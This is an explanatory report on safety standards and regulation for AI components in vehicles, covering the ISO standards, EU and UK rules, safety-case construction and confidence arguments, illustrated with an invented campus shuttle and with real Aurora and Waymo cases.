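### Road vehicles: faults, weaknesses and AI elements

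ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Its required software process gets stricter with each grade, and testers must measure, among other things, how much of the code their tests run. This measurement is informative for the shuttle's rule module because three tests, one for each command, run every branch of its three rules, and a reviewer can compare each result with the requirement.

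Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing, is almost useless for the camera network. A neural network is a short program that repeats simple arithmetic with millions of stored numbers, so a single image runs almost every line whether or not the network finds the person in it. For the braking controller, ISO 26262 is more helpful because it recommends formal verification for its two highest safety grades. The controller's proof could count as evidence of that kind, although the standard was designed around software that people write by hand.

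ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a memory error that changes one of a network's weights. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a fault, because a function isn't good enough for some situation or because people misuse it in a foreseeable way. A network's failure to detect a person usually falls under ISO 21448, for example when the network runs exactly as trained but overlooks someone against a low sun. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such failures, test the hazardous situations they know about, and then have to argue that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low.

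ISO 21448 suits all three components because it covers weaknesses that come from either data or a specification. The steward's raised hand is a triggering condition for the rule module, low sun for the camera network, and a wet road for the braking controller. Of the documents compared here, ISO 21448 gives a reviewer the clearest grounds for asking whether hand-written rules suit the place where the vehicle drives. The search it requires for unknown situations is difficult and can't be guaranteed to succeed. BMW's engineers knew of no method that finds every hazard, even on motorways.

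ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI elements in vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers have to set safety requirements for the AI element, specify and check its datasets, analyse its errors, present an assurance argument and plan for monitoring after release. Most of these requirements concern machine learning, so they are mainly relevant to the shuttle's camera network. A rule module in ordinary code stays under the two older standards.

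Nolte and colleagues pointed out a gap between requirements on the vehicle and requirements on the network, and the specification does not close it. A team could follow all of the specification's dataset guidance and still allow a distance error of 3 m when the braking calculation permits only 1.5 m.

### Factories and process plants

For machinery and industrial control, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) classifies AI in two ways. It is a technical report, which informs readers and sets no requirements. One classification concerns the technology:

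- **Class I:** existing functional-safety standards are enough to develop and review it.
- **Class II:** existing standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify other methods that give the required properties.
- **Class III:** no adequate set of methods is known.

The shuttle's rule module belongs in Class I. The braking controller is probably in Class II, because verifiers can check what code reviews can't. The camera network's class depends on how often it may miss a person. Statistical testing might put it in Class II if the limit is one person in 10,000, but no known method would provide the evidence for a limit of one in ten million, which suggests Class III.

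The other classification is by how the AI is used. At level A, the AI is part of a safety-related system in operation. At level B, engineers use it only to develop such a system. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by increasing how often that function has to respond to dangerous situations. At level D, the AI is separated and its behaviour controlled so that it cannot affect the safety function. Levels A and B are each split in two, depending on whether the AI can lead to automated decisions.

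Adding a guard without AI could move the shuttle's camera network from level A to level C. Winther and Fredriksen recommend this approach, preferring "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". Meeting the 10⁻⁷ target would still depend on the failure rates of both the network and the guard. If a new version of the network failed ten times as often, collisions would be ten times as frequent, even with the safety function unchanged. Engineers who tested the network less because it was at level C would be relying on a failure rate they no longer measured.

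ISO and IEC are developing the report's approach into a technical specification, TS 22440, which is still a draft. Unlike the report, it is meant to contain requirements, so a customer could write it into a contract.

### Laws that regulate the whole vehicle

The UN rules on automated driving, adopted in June 2026, require a safety case, in-service monitoring and a safety management system, which is the set of responsibilities and procedures a company uses to find and control risks. These duties apply to the automated driving system as a whole, so they cover modular and end-to-end shuttles equally.

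Monitoring helps a large fleet far more than a small one. Suppose the shuttle's true collision rate is ten per million hours, which is ten times the operator's limit. A hundred shuttles driving nonstop would have about nine collisions in the first year, enough to reveal the problem. One shuttle would have less than a one-in-ten chance of a collision in that time. Its operator would learn more from recording near misses and how often the guard intervenes.

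The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the United Kingdom's safety principles, whose draft also dates from June 2026, to aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. This is a stricter comparison than most crash statistics make, because they include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is measured against all drivers, so it doesn't directly establish that its cars match a careful one. Establishing that would require an estimate of how often careful drivers crash, and police records seldom identify which drivers were careful.

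The EU's AI Act regulates partly by technique and partly by product. Its definition of AI includes machine learning and logic-based systems that infer, but excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote. EASA draws a similar distinction. The Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that falls under listed EU product laws and requires assessment by an outside body. Requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

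These duties don't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves to vehicle and aviation law. That is why EASA is writing its own rules. If the campus shuttle needed EU approval as a road vehicle, its operator would probably meet the Act's requirements through that approval.

The high-risk duties also come later than planned. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, proposed amending both the AI Act and the EU's basic aviation law. The adopted version entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). It moves the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act itself and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, the date that applies to most safety components.

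### Rules for techniques or rules for outcomes

The argument for technique-specific rules starts from the limits of testing. The shuttle would need 30 million failure-free encounters to show directly that its failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per encounter, so whoever approves it has to judge evidence about its parts. That evidence differs by technique, and a general rule can fail for some techniques, as code-coverage measurement does for neural networks. An assessor who knows that video frames aren't independent, or that a proof holds only from certain starting states, can reject a bad argument that a generalist might accept.

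Supporters of outcome-based rules reply that people on the campus care whether the shuttle hits them, not how its engineers trained it. Rules for specific techniques also become outdated. EASA's first proposal leaves out reinforcement learning, which is used to train many learned controllers, and one driving model may now combine imitation, reinforcement learning and a language model. Regulating techniques can also encourage the wrong choice, since a company might write thousands of rules by hand to avoid the requirements for AI. Following a method doesn't guarantee a good result either. SMIRK went through all six stages of AMLAS with a safety cage that rejected a construction worker.

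The main objection to outcome-based rules is that the outcome isn't known when the regulator has to decide. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles can only be driven after release, and each major software change makes the earlier miles weaker evidence. Requiring a safety case doesn't solve this, because an assessor still needs some basis for deciding whether 30,000 test encounters are enough.

A limit on harm for the whole vehicle and technique-specific guidance for judging the evidence about its parts therefore work better together than either does alone. The limit should come first, because a network's meeting every dataset objective is irrelevant to the decision if the shuttle still can't stop for someone behind a parked van. Even together, the two approaches provide little specific guidance for the hand-written rule module, so the shuttle's engineers would have to use ISO 21448 to justify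 the module's vocabulary.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Component kinds covered | Evidence required or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published 2024, guidance | Learned components, Levels 1 and 2 | Representative data, coverage of the operating domain, tests of the model |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, comments closed | Supervised and unsupervised learning, Levels 1 and 2 | AI assurance, human factors and ethics assessments |
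| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft, comments closed | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 | Sound data, scenarios or knowledge base, and performance beyond them |
| EUROCAE/SAE standard | Draft, planned for 31 December 2026 | AI in aviation | Final requirements not yet published |
| UK CAA special condition | Put out for consultation | Machine learning | Additional assurance where existing specifications fall short |
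| ISO 26262 | Published, 2018 edition | All electronics and software, designed for hand-written code | Graded development process, tests, hardware failure rates |
| ISO 21448 | Published 2022 | All three kinds | Search for triggering conditions, tests, argument about unknown hazards |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 | AI elements, mostly learned | Safety requirements, dataset checks, error analysis, assurance argument |
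| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published 2024, informative | All AI, by class and use | None, since it only informs |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft | AI in safety-related systems | Requirements still in draft |
| UN rules on automated driving | Adopted June 2026 | Whole driving system, any technique | Safety case, safety management system, in-service monitoring |
| UK safety principles | Draft, June 2026 | Whole vehicle, any technique | Safety at least equal to careful and competent drivers |
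| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Learned components and symbolic ones that infer | Risk management, data quality, records, oversight, accuracy, robustness |

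## Writing, reviewing and updating the single safety case

Whoever approves the shuttle must decide whether it may drive among people on the campus. The evidence consists of counts of people the system failed to detect, a proof about braking, a checked set of rules, and an argument about failures that the camera network and the lidar guard share. The engineers have to combine this evidence into one safety case that an outsider can follow and challenge.

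### The order of work

They work from the top down.

1. State the top claim with its number and its setting: "On campus roads, at up to 10 m/s, in daylight and in dry weather or light rain, the shuttle hits a person in at most one encounter in ten million."
2. Split the claim by hazard. The moving shuttle may fail to stop for someone in open view, someone may emerge from behind a van too close ahead, or a waiting shuttle may set off towards a person.
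3. For each hazard, write what each component must do, in the form its evidence can support. The camera network gets a failure rate, the braking controller a statement about every distance and speed, and the rule module a logical formula.
4. Write the contracts that join these claims, so that each component guarantees what the next one assumes.
5. List the remaining assumptions. Name a person who answers for each, and a measurement that would reveal its failure.
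6. Record the doubts the team considered, including those it dismissed, with the reasons.

Developers of real vehicles begin in much the same way, though often with a vaguer claim. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries in Texas, gives its top claim in *Safety case framework development and tailoring* as "Our Self-Driving Vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads" and divides it into five safety principles. Salay and colleagues objected in 2021 that Aurora's published claims are general even at the lowest level, citing "The systems engineering process is appropriate for safety critical design". A public template can reasonably be general, and Aurora's internal case may be far more specific. But it is hard to think of an observation that would refute that claim, whereas thirteen collisions in a million hours would refute the shuttle's.

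The fifth step is the easiest to skimp. For the shuttle, part of the list might look like this:

| Assumption | Who answers for it | What would reveal its failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tyres and road allow braking at 5 m/s² | Maintenance manager | Measured braking at every stop |
| Light and weather resemble those in the tests | Perception engineer | Light and rain sensors, spot checks with the reference instrument |
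| The shuttle never exceeds 10 m/s | Vehicle engineer | Wheel-speed sensor separate from the controller |
| The shuttle meets about ten people an hour | Campus operator | Monthly count of encounters |
| The camera network and the guard rarely fail together | Safety engineer | Log of every encounter in which either one failed |

All of these can fail even if the software doesn't change. If the university opens a new lecture hall and the shuttle meets twice as many people, the limit per encounter falls from 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁸, and the engineering team may not notice.

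### Drawing the argument

Engineers usually draw the safety case as a tree in one of two notations. Goal structuring notation (GSN) has separate symbols for a claim (a goal), the way a claim is split into smaller ones (a strategy), evidence (a solution), context and assumptions. Claims-argument-evidence (CAE) has fewer parts. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of an object, and evidence as an artefact that establishes facts people can trust. The argument is the rule that leads from the evidence, or from smaller claims, to the claim.

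| Part of the shuttle's case | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| The camera network and the guard both fail in at most a stated share of encounters | Goal | Claim |
| Multiply their failure rates and allow for shared failures | Strategy | Argument |
| The guard has its own power supply and brakes | Assumption | Side claim |
| Records of 30,000 test encounters | Solution | Evidence |

The choice between them matters less than where the safety case uses deductive and inductive reasoning. The conclusion of a deductive step must be true if its premises are. An inductive step generalises, for example from a sample of encounters to all encounters. Salay and colleagues follow John Rushby's suggestion that the inner steps of a safety case should be deductive, with inductive steps only at the leaves, where evidence directly supports a claim.

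Separating inductive from deductive steps in the shuttle's safety case lets reviewers check each one. A statistician can judge the inductive step "No misses in 30,000 encounters, so the miss rate is below 10⁻⁴". Anyone can check the multiplication in the deductive step "The miss rate is below 10⁻⁴ and the guard misses at most one in 1,000 of those cases, so both fail in at most 10⁻⁷ of encounters". If the case instead argued "we tested the camera network thoroughly, proved the controller and checked the rules, so the shuttle is safe", the step at the top of the tree would be inductive, and a reviewer who doubted it couldn't tell which piece of evidence to ask for.

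Deductive steps only work if the team writes down every premise, including ones that are awkward to admit. For example, splitting the top claim by hazard is deductive only if the team adds the premise that the list of hazards is complete. Nobody can prove that premise, so it becomes a separate leaf, supported by the hazard analysis and by experience on the campus.

Even a leaf of the safety case, where evidence directly supports a claim, can contain an unstated inference. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, therefore divide the use of evidence into two steps. The measured claim states what the evidence is, such as "the network missed nobody in 30,000 images". The useful claim states what it means, such as "the network misses at most one person in 10,000". To judge the step between them, they recommend asking how much more likely the evidence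 is if the useful claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose the 30,000 images come from 600 encounters, and the network misses 0.1% of people, ten times the rate the claim allows. It would still have a 55% chance of getting through all 600 encounters without a miss. A network that just meets the claim would have a 94% chance, so the test hardly distinguishes them. With 30,000 separate encounters, the worse network would pass about once in ten trillion attempts.

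### The shuttle's case, first and second version

The engineers can now combine the figures for the case of a person in open view ahead of the moving shuttle. The figures and the shuttle are invented.

In the first version, the camera network and the lidar guard have the failure rates used earlier (listed in the table below), so both fail in 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ of encounters. A collision can also happen with perfect sensing if the ground is too slippery. Say this is so in two encounters in 10,000, and that the shuttle, which monitors its grip and slows down when grip is poor, fails to notice in one such case in 1,000. Undetected poor grip then adds 2 × 10⁻⁷:

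1.1 × 10⁻⁶ + 2 × 10⁻⁷ = 1.3 × 10⁻⁶

That is thirteen times the target of 10⁻⁷, so the case fails.

The guard has its own braking circuit, so weak ordinary brakes, which have a probability of 10⁻⁵ per encounter, cause a collision only if the guard fails too. This adds 10⁻⁸ to the probability of a collision per encounter, provided the guard measures how fast the shuttle is actually slowing. As first described, the guard leaves the controller in charge while the controller commands full braking, so it would not intervene even if weak brakes let the shuttle hit the person.

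Improving the camera network would be a poor remedy. Showing that a better network fails a tenth as often would take 300,000 failure-free encounters, more than three years of nonstop driving for one shuttle, and the sum would still be 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. The engineers instead add a second lidar behind its own window and test the guard until they can support a claim of one failure in 10,000. They end the service earlier when fog comes in, which cuts shared failures to 0.05%. They also cancel it on frosty mornings, which cuts slippery encounters to one in 100,000.

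| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Camera network fails | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Share of those failures that also blind the guard | 1% | 0.05% |
| Guard fails for its own reasons | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Both fail | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Undetected poor grip | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Sum per encounter | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Target | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |

The second version passes narrowly, provided that the other two hazards and any unlisted causes fit into the remaining 3 × 10⁻⁸. Shared failures make up 5 × 10⁻⁸ of the sum, and the case would fail again if they were 0.1% of camera failures instead of 0.05%. The estimate for shared failures also has the weakest evidence, since it rests on staged failures and a physical argument for each cause. A reviewer with only one day for the case should probably spend it checking that estimate.

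The braking controller and the rule module each have a proof, so they add nothing to either sum. Doubt about the proofs and the rules is not quantified here.

### Why two claims at 95% can give only 90%

The sum of 7 × 10⁻⁸ depends on several measured rates, and the engineers have only limited confidence in each. Suppose they are 95% confident in their claim about the camera network's rate and 95% confident in the one about the guard's. Their confidence that both claims are true is then between 90%, if the two are never false together, and 95%, if they are always false together.

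Without knowing how the doubts overlap, the engineers can rely only on the lower figure. For n claims, the general rule is

joint confidence ≥ (sum of the n confidences) − (n − 1), or zero if this is negative

The second version uses five measured rates: camera failures, guard failures, failures shared by both, slippery encounters, and slippery encounters that the grip monitor misses. At 95% confidence in each, the joint confidence could be as low as 75%. For 95% joint confidence, the engineers need 99% in each, which takes about 46,000 failure-free encounters for a rate of 10⁻⁴ instead of 30,000. The larger test is feasible, and a team that plans for it before testing won't have to start again.

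### The dispute over scoring a whole argument

The same rule works much worse for an entire safety case, where twenty claims at 95% confidence give a joint confidence of zero. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend either this rule or multiplying the confidences together. They have withdrawn both for general use, because the result falls as the argument tree gets taller and hardly depends on the argument's content. Multiplication also lowers confidence when good practice adds evidence. If a proof and a test campaign both support the claim that the controller brakes in time, an assessor should be surer than with either alone, yet multiplying 95% by 95% gives about 90%.

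One new method distinguishes subclaims that cover different circumstances from subclaims that support the same conclusion in different ways, and uses a different formula for each case. Other researchers build Bayesian networks, which pass probabilities from the evidence up to the top claim, or use Dempster-Shafer theory, which keeps disbelief separate from lack of knowledge. These methods require a lot of judgement. One Bayesian method, for example, needs a degree of belief for every leaf, a strength for every link and a "leakage" figure for every parent claim.

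Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway tried to check these numerical methods by reproducing their published examples. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports that they had little success and that some methods gave implausible results. Graydon and Holloway concluded that numerical methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system goes into service. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method avoids the published counterexamples. That is useful, but it doesn't show that systems with high scores have fewer accidents than systems with low scores.

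There are reasonable arguments for and against using numbers in general. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood "fair chance" in different ways, a misunderstanding that a percentage would have prevented. They also recall that the Challenger space shuttle's managers relied on calculated risks while their engineers had serious doubts about seals in the cold.

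For the campus shuttle, putting a number on doubt about the proofs would do more harm than good. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure of the braking equation, on which both the controller's proof and the guard's handover distance depend, and that one encounter in 10,000 would end in a collision if the equation were wrong. The doubt then adds 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ to the estimated probability of a collision per encounter, which is ten times the whole target. For the doubt to fit within the 3 × 10⁻⁸ left in the target, the assessor would have to be 99.97% sure, and nobody can tell 99% confidence in an equation from 99.97%. Measuring the shuttle's braking again would be more useful.

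Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar distinction. When a claim includes a failure rate, they calculate with that rate inside the argument. They treat confidence that a claim is true as a separate, subjective estimate made by people who have read the argument.

Practitioners seem to prefer qualitative ways of gaining confidence in a safety case. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases, and most preferred qualitative methods and distrusted numerical ones. The most common methods were peer review, searching for defeaters and comparing the case with a checklist. The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, so they may not be typical.

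### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A defeater is a specific doubt that would, if true, undermine a step in the argument. Teams look for defeaters because people who write a safety case tend to notice whatever supports it. Bloomfield and Rushby make this search part of their method, Assurance 2.0. The assessor first checks the logic and the evidence, then challenges the case with defeaters, and only then, if at all, estimates confidence. The team must either answer each defeater or openly accept it as a residual doubt with negligible risk. The method's standard is that no credible new information would change the verdict.

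One doubt about the shuttle is that the guard's handover distance of 15.1 m assumes emergency braking at 7 m/s², but the shuttle also operates in light rain and may not be able to brake that hard on wet tarmac. If 5% of encounters happen in rain and the guard stops too late in a tenth of them, it fails in 5 encounters in 1,000, which is fifty times the rate in the second version. The engineers can answer this doubt by limiting the shuttle to 8.8 m/s in rain. It then needs only 15 m, including the delay and the clearance, even if it brakes at 5 m/s². They keep both the doubt and the answer in the case so that anyone who later wants to raise the limit can see why it exists.

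Researchers disagree about whether answering a defeater only restores the argument to its earlier strength or makes it stronger. On the second view, a claim that has survived twenty serious objections deserves more confidence than one that nobody has challenged. This is closer to how people judge claims, but it becomes risky when a team measures confidence by counting resolved defeaters. A count such as "17 of 20 defeaters resolved" goes up when the team adds and resolves easy ones, and the three unresolved ones could invalidate the argument.

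*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds the category of contextual doubt, which arises from conditions outside the developer's control and is well suited to vehicles. The shuttle's engineers can't resolve such doubts by analysis, and monitoring the shuttle in operation may be the only way to handle them.

### York's BIG argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a safety argument should include, whereas Assurance 2.0 concerns how well an argument stands up. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The structure combines an argument about ethics, one about the safety of the whole system and one, using AMLAS, about any model trained for a specific purpose. A fourth argument covers general-purpose models, and the shuttle would need it only if a large language or vision model helped to drive.

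The ethics argument is the part the shuttle's engineers would most likely have left out. Pedestrians bear most of the risk and may never ride the shuttle. Somebody has to explain to them, or to their representatives, why one collision in a million hours is acceptable. They might also ask whether 60 test encounters with wheelchair users are enough. Engineers can't answer either question by adding up failure rates.

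Assurance 2.0 and York's BIG argument are compatible, and a team could search for defeaters in every part of the BIG argument. It gives less help with judging whether a particular piece of evidence is strong enough, which is where Assurance 2.0 is strongest. Both rely on safety cases, and Habli and colleagues acknowledge that we lack robust evidence that safety cases are an effective way of regulating, and that industries adopted them because they seemed sensible. A review after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted how a safety case can become paperwork that does little for safety.

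### Outside reviews of real cases

Few outsiders have seen the safety case of a driverless vehicle, but in early 2026 Aurora hired the engineering firm Edge Case to review Aurora's safety case. After three months, the firm judged it "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained". Edge Case reviewed the structure of the entire case but checked only a sample of the claims, which it chose itself. It compared the safety case with federal guidance and standards such as ISO 26262 and UL 4600, an American standard for safety cases of autonomous products.

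Sampling is the only practical way to review a large case, but it limits what the review can conclude. Suppose a reviewer picks 60 claims at random and finds them all sound. By the zero-failure rule, fewer than about 5% of all claims are unsound, which still allows nearly 50 unsound claims in a case with 1,000. One unsound claim about shared failures would invalidate the shuttle's case. A reviewer should therefore check every claim that the top claim depends on heavily and sample the rest. Edge Case's announcement doesn't give the sample size or any weaknesses the firm found.

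Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case*, a trade-press report, repeats the companies' assurance that Urmson had no part in selecting the project or influencing the findings. A firm with such a tie can do careful work, but outsiders who can't see the findings have to rely on Edge Case's independence, which is imperfect here. The review is good evidence that Aurora has an organised, current safety case, but weaker evidence that its lorries are safe.

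An audit can also cover only the process. Waymo (2025) reports that the testing company TÜV SÜD examined how Waymo creates claims, identifies evidence and manages the whole programme, and interviewed staff to check that they follow the policies. The auditors confirmed that the programme satisfies ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases. Such an audit can find that a company doesn't follow its own rules, but it wouldn't detect a false claim that went through all the required steps.

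Few published safety cases are available for studying typical flaws. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched papers from 2004 to 2024 and often found partial safety cases with no defeaters. It collected six safety arguments from ten papers, some of them the team's own work on small drones, and sorted the defeaters into seven categories. Six arguments are too few to show how common each flaw is. The lack of defeaters in the other cases is more informative, though some may have been left out to save space. SMIRK's published case did not list the failure on the construction worker, which suggests that even careful and open teams miss important defeaters.

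### A reviewer's checklist

*Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) observes that methods for reviewing these cases are still immature. *Assessing a Safety Case*, a guide for reviewers, usefully scores whether a company has a proper procedure separately from whether it has followed it. The questions below concern the evidence itself.

| Part of the case | Ask for | Send it back if |
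|---|---|---|
| Learned perception | Failures per encounter in each condition, with the number of encounters and the confidence level | The count is of images, or the tested network differs from the installed one |
| Learned control | The exact property, the starting states, the measured braking and the name and settings of the tool | The proof covers a full-precision network and the vehicle runs a compressed one |
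| Symbolic component | Each formula beside the sentence it translates, and the output for every input, including "unknown" | Nobody who knows the route has reviewed the rules |
| Contracts | Both sides' definitions, units and time limits | A guarantee is weaker than the assumption that relies on it |
| Runtime guard | A list of everything it shares with the parts it guards, and its rate of needless stops | The case multiplies failure rates without an argument for each shared cause |
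| End-to-end network | Paired tests with and without a person in the road | The model's written explanations serve as evidence that it brakes |

A reviewer of the whole case can ask which single figure would make the top claim fail if it doubled. The shuttle's engineers should immediately answer that it is the figure for shared failures. A team that has to work out the answer probably hasn't used its safety case to make decisions.

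### What a change reopens

A safety case describes one version of a system in one place. When something changes, the contracts help engineers work out which evidence to collect again.

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained camera network | Its failure rate, its error bound and the failures it shares with the guard | The controller's proof, if the new network keeps the error within 1.5 m |
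| Changed rule | Model checking, the search for conflicts and gaps, and trials on the route | The controller's proof, and the camera tests unless the rule needs a new fact |
| Changed braking controller | Its proof, and the camera's error bound, since braking alters what the camera sees | The rule module's proof |
| New campus or city | Camera failure rates, braking measurements, the rules' vocabulary and the number of encounters | The proofs, wherever their assumptions are still true |

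The model checker can recheck the rules in seconds, but a retrained camera network has to be tested on another 30,000 encounters, which takes one shuttle 125 days of nonstop driving. A team that retrains every month can't finish that test with one shuttle before the next retraining. It has to release less often, test with at least five shuttles or settle for a weaker claim.

Zheng and colleagues recommend giving contracts version numbers and updating them together with the model, the training data and the operating domain. The shuttle's operator also needs to know when any of these changes. Lee and colleagues point out that some applications depend on models from other companies, which may update them without notice. The operator's purchase contract should forbid updates that the safety team hasn't approved.

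The assumptions need checking even when nobody changes anything, and the operator can test some of them against the log of failures that the guard catches. If the camera network fails in one encounter in 10,000, as claimed, the guard should catch about two failures in three months of nonstop driving. If that rate is right, the chance of seven or more is below 1%. Seven or more would therefore give the operator good reason to stop the service and reopen the safety case, probably before anyone had been hurt.

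Someone also needs the authority to act on such a warning. At Aurora, a board of senior leaders receives an update on the status of the safety cases every quarter and can approve, restrict or postpone planned operations.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recalls, filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), are the best public record of a company reopening its safety claims about a driverless fleet. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected the water, slowed down and drove on. Perception had worked, but the car responded wrongly. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, while it worked on a permanent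 fix. Narrowing the operating domain is usually the quickest response to a failed claim, because it needs no new software. The shuttle's operator would do the same by cancelling the service.

The freeway recalls were harder to close. The filing NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives this sequence:

- In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures.
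- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.
- In June, the company recalled 3,871 driving systems and updated their software. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

Waymo named two causes, which could act together. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it sometimes gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Better perception would fix only the first cause, so a safety case would need separate claims and evidence for each. Waymo's update addressed both, and also made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

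The problem came back in the autumn. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper article, reports from the November filings that eight Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo narrowed the scope of operation on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes three days later. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department noted that the latest incidents came after earlier corrective actions. Waymo then paused freeway service in other states as well. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that California's ban will stay until there is enough evidence that the cars can drive safely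 on freeways.

None of the eleven autumn events caused a collision, so they could not have appeared in the company's injury statistics. Someone found them by counting entries into closed lanes, a breach that can precede an injury. Seven cars that make the same mistake on one day probably share a cause, much like successive video frames, so anyone assessing a fix should count separate closures rather than cars.

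The claim that a fix works is a new claim, and it can be false. In December 2025 Waymo recalled software that let cars stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether that update had worked. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

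Waymo's other November recall involved a problem similar to the shuttle's with the steward. Tiền Phong reports that in May a car stopped correctly for a police officer directing traffic. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and the car moved off without a signal to go and collided with another vehicle. If the shuttle's engineers add a raised hand to the rule module's vocabulary, they also need a rule that a stop signal holds until the steward cancels it. The camera network's contract must also require it to output "steward hidden" separately from "no steward".
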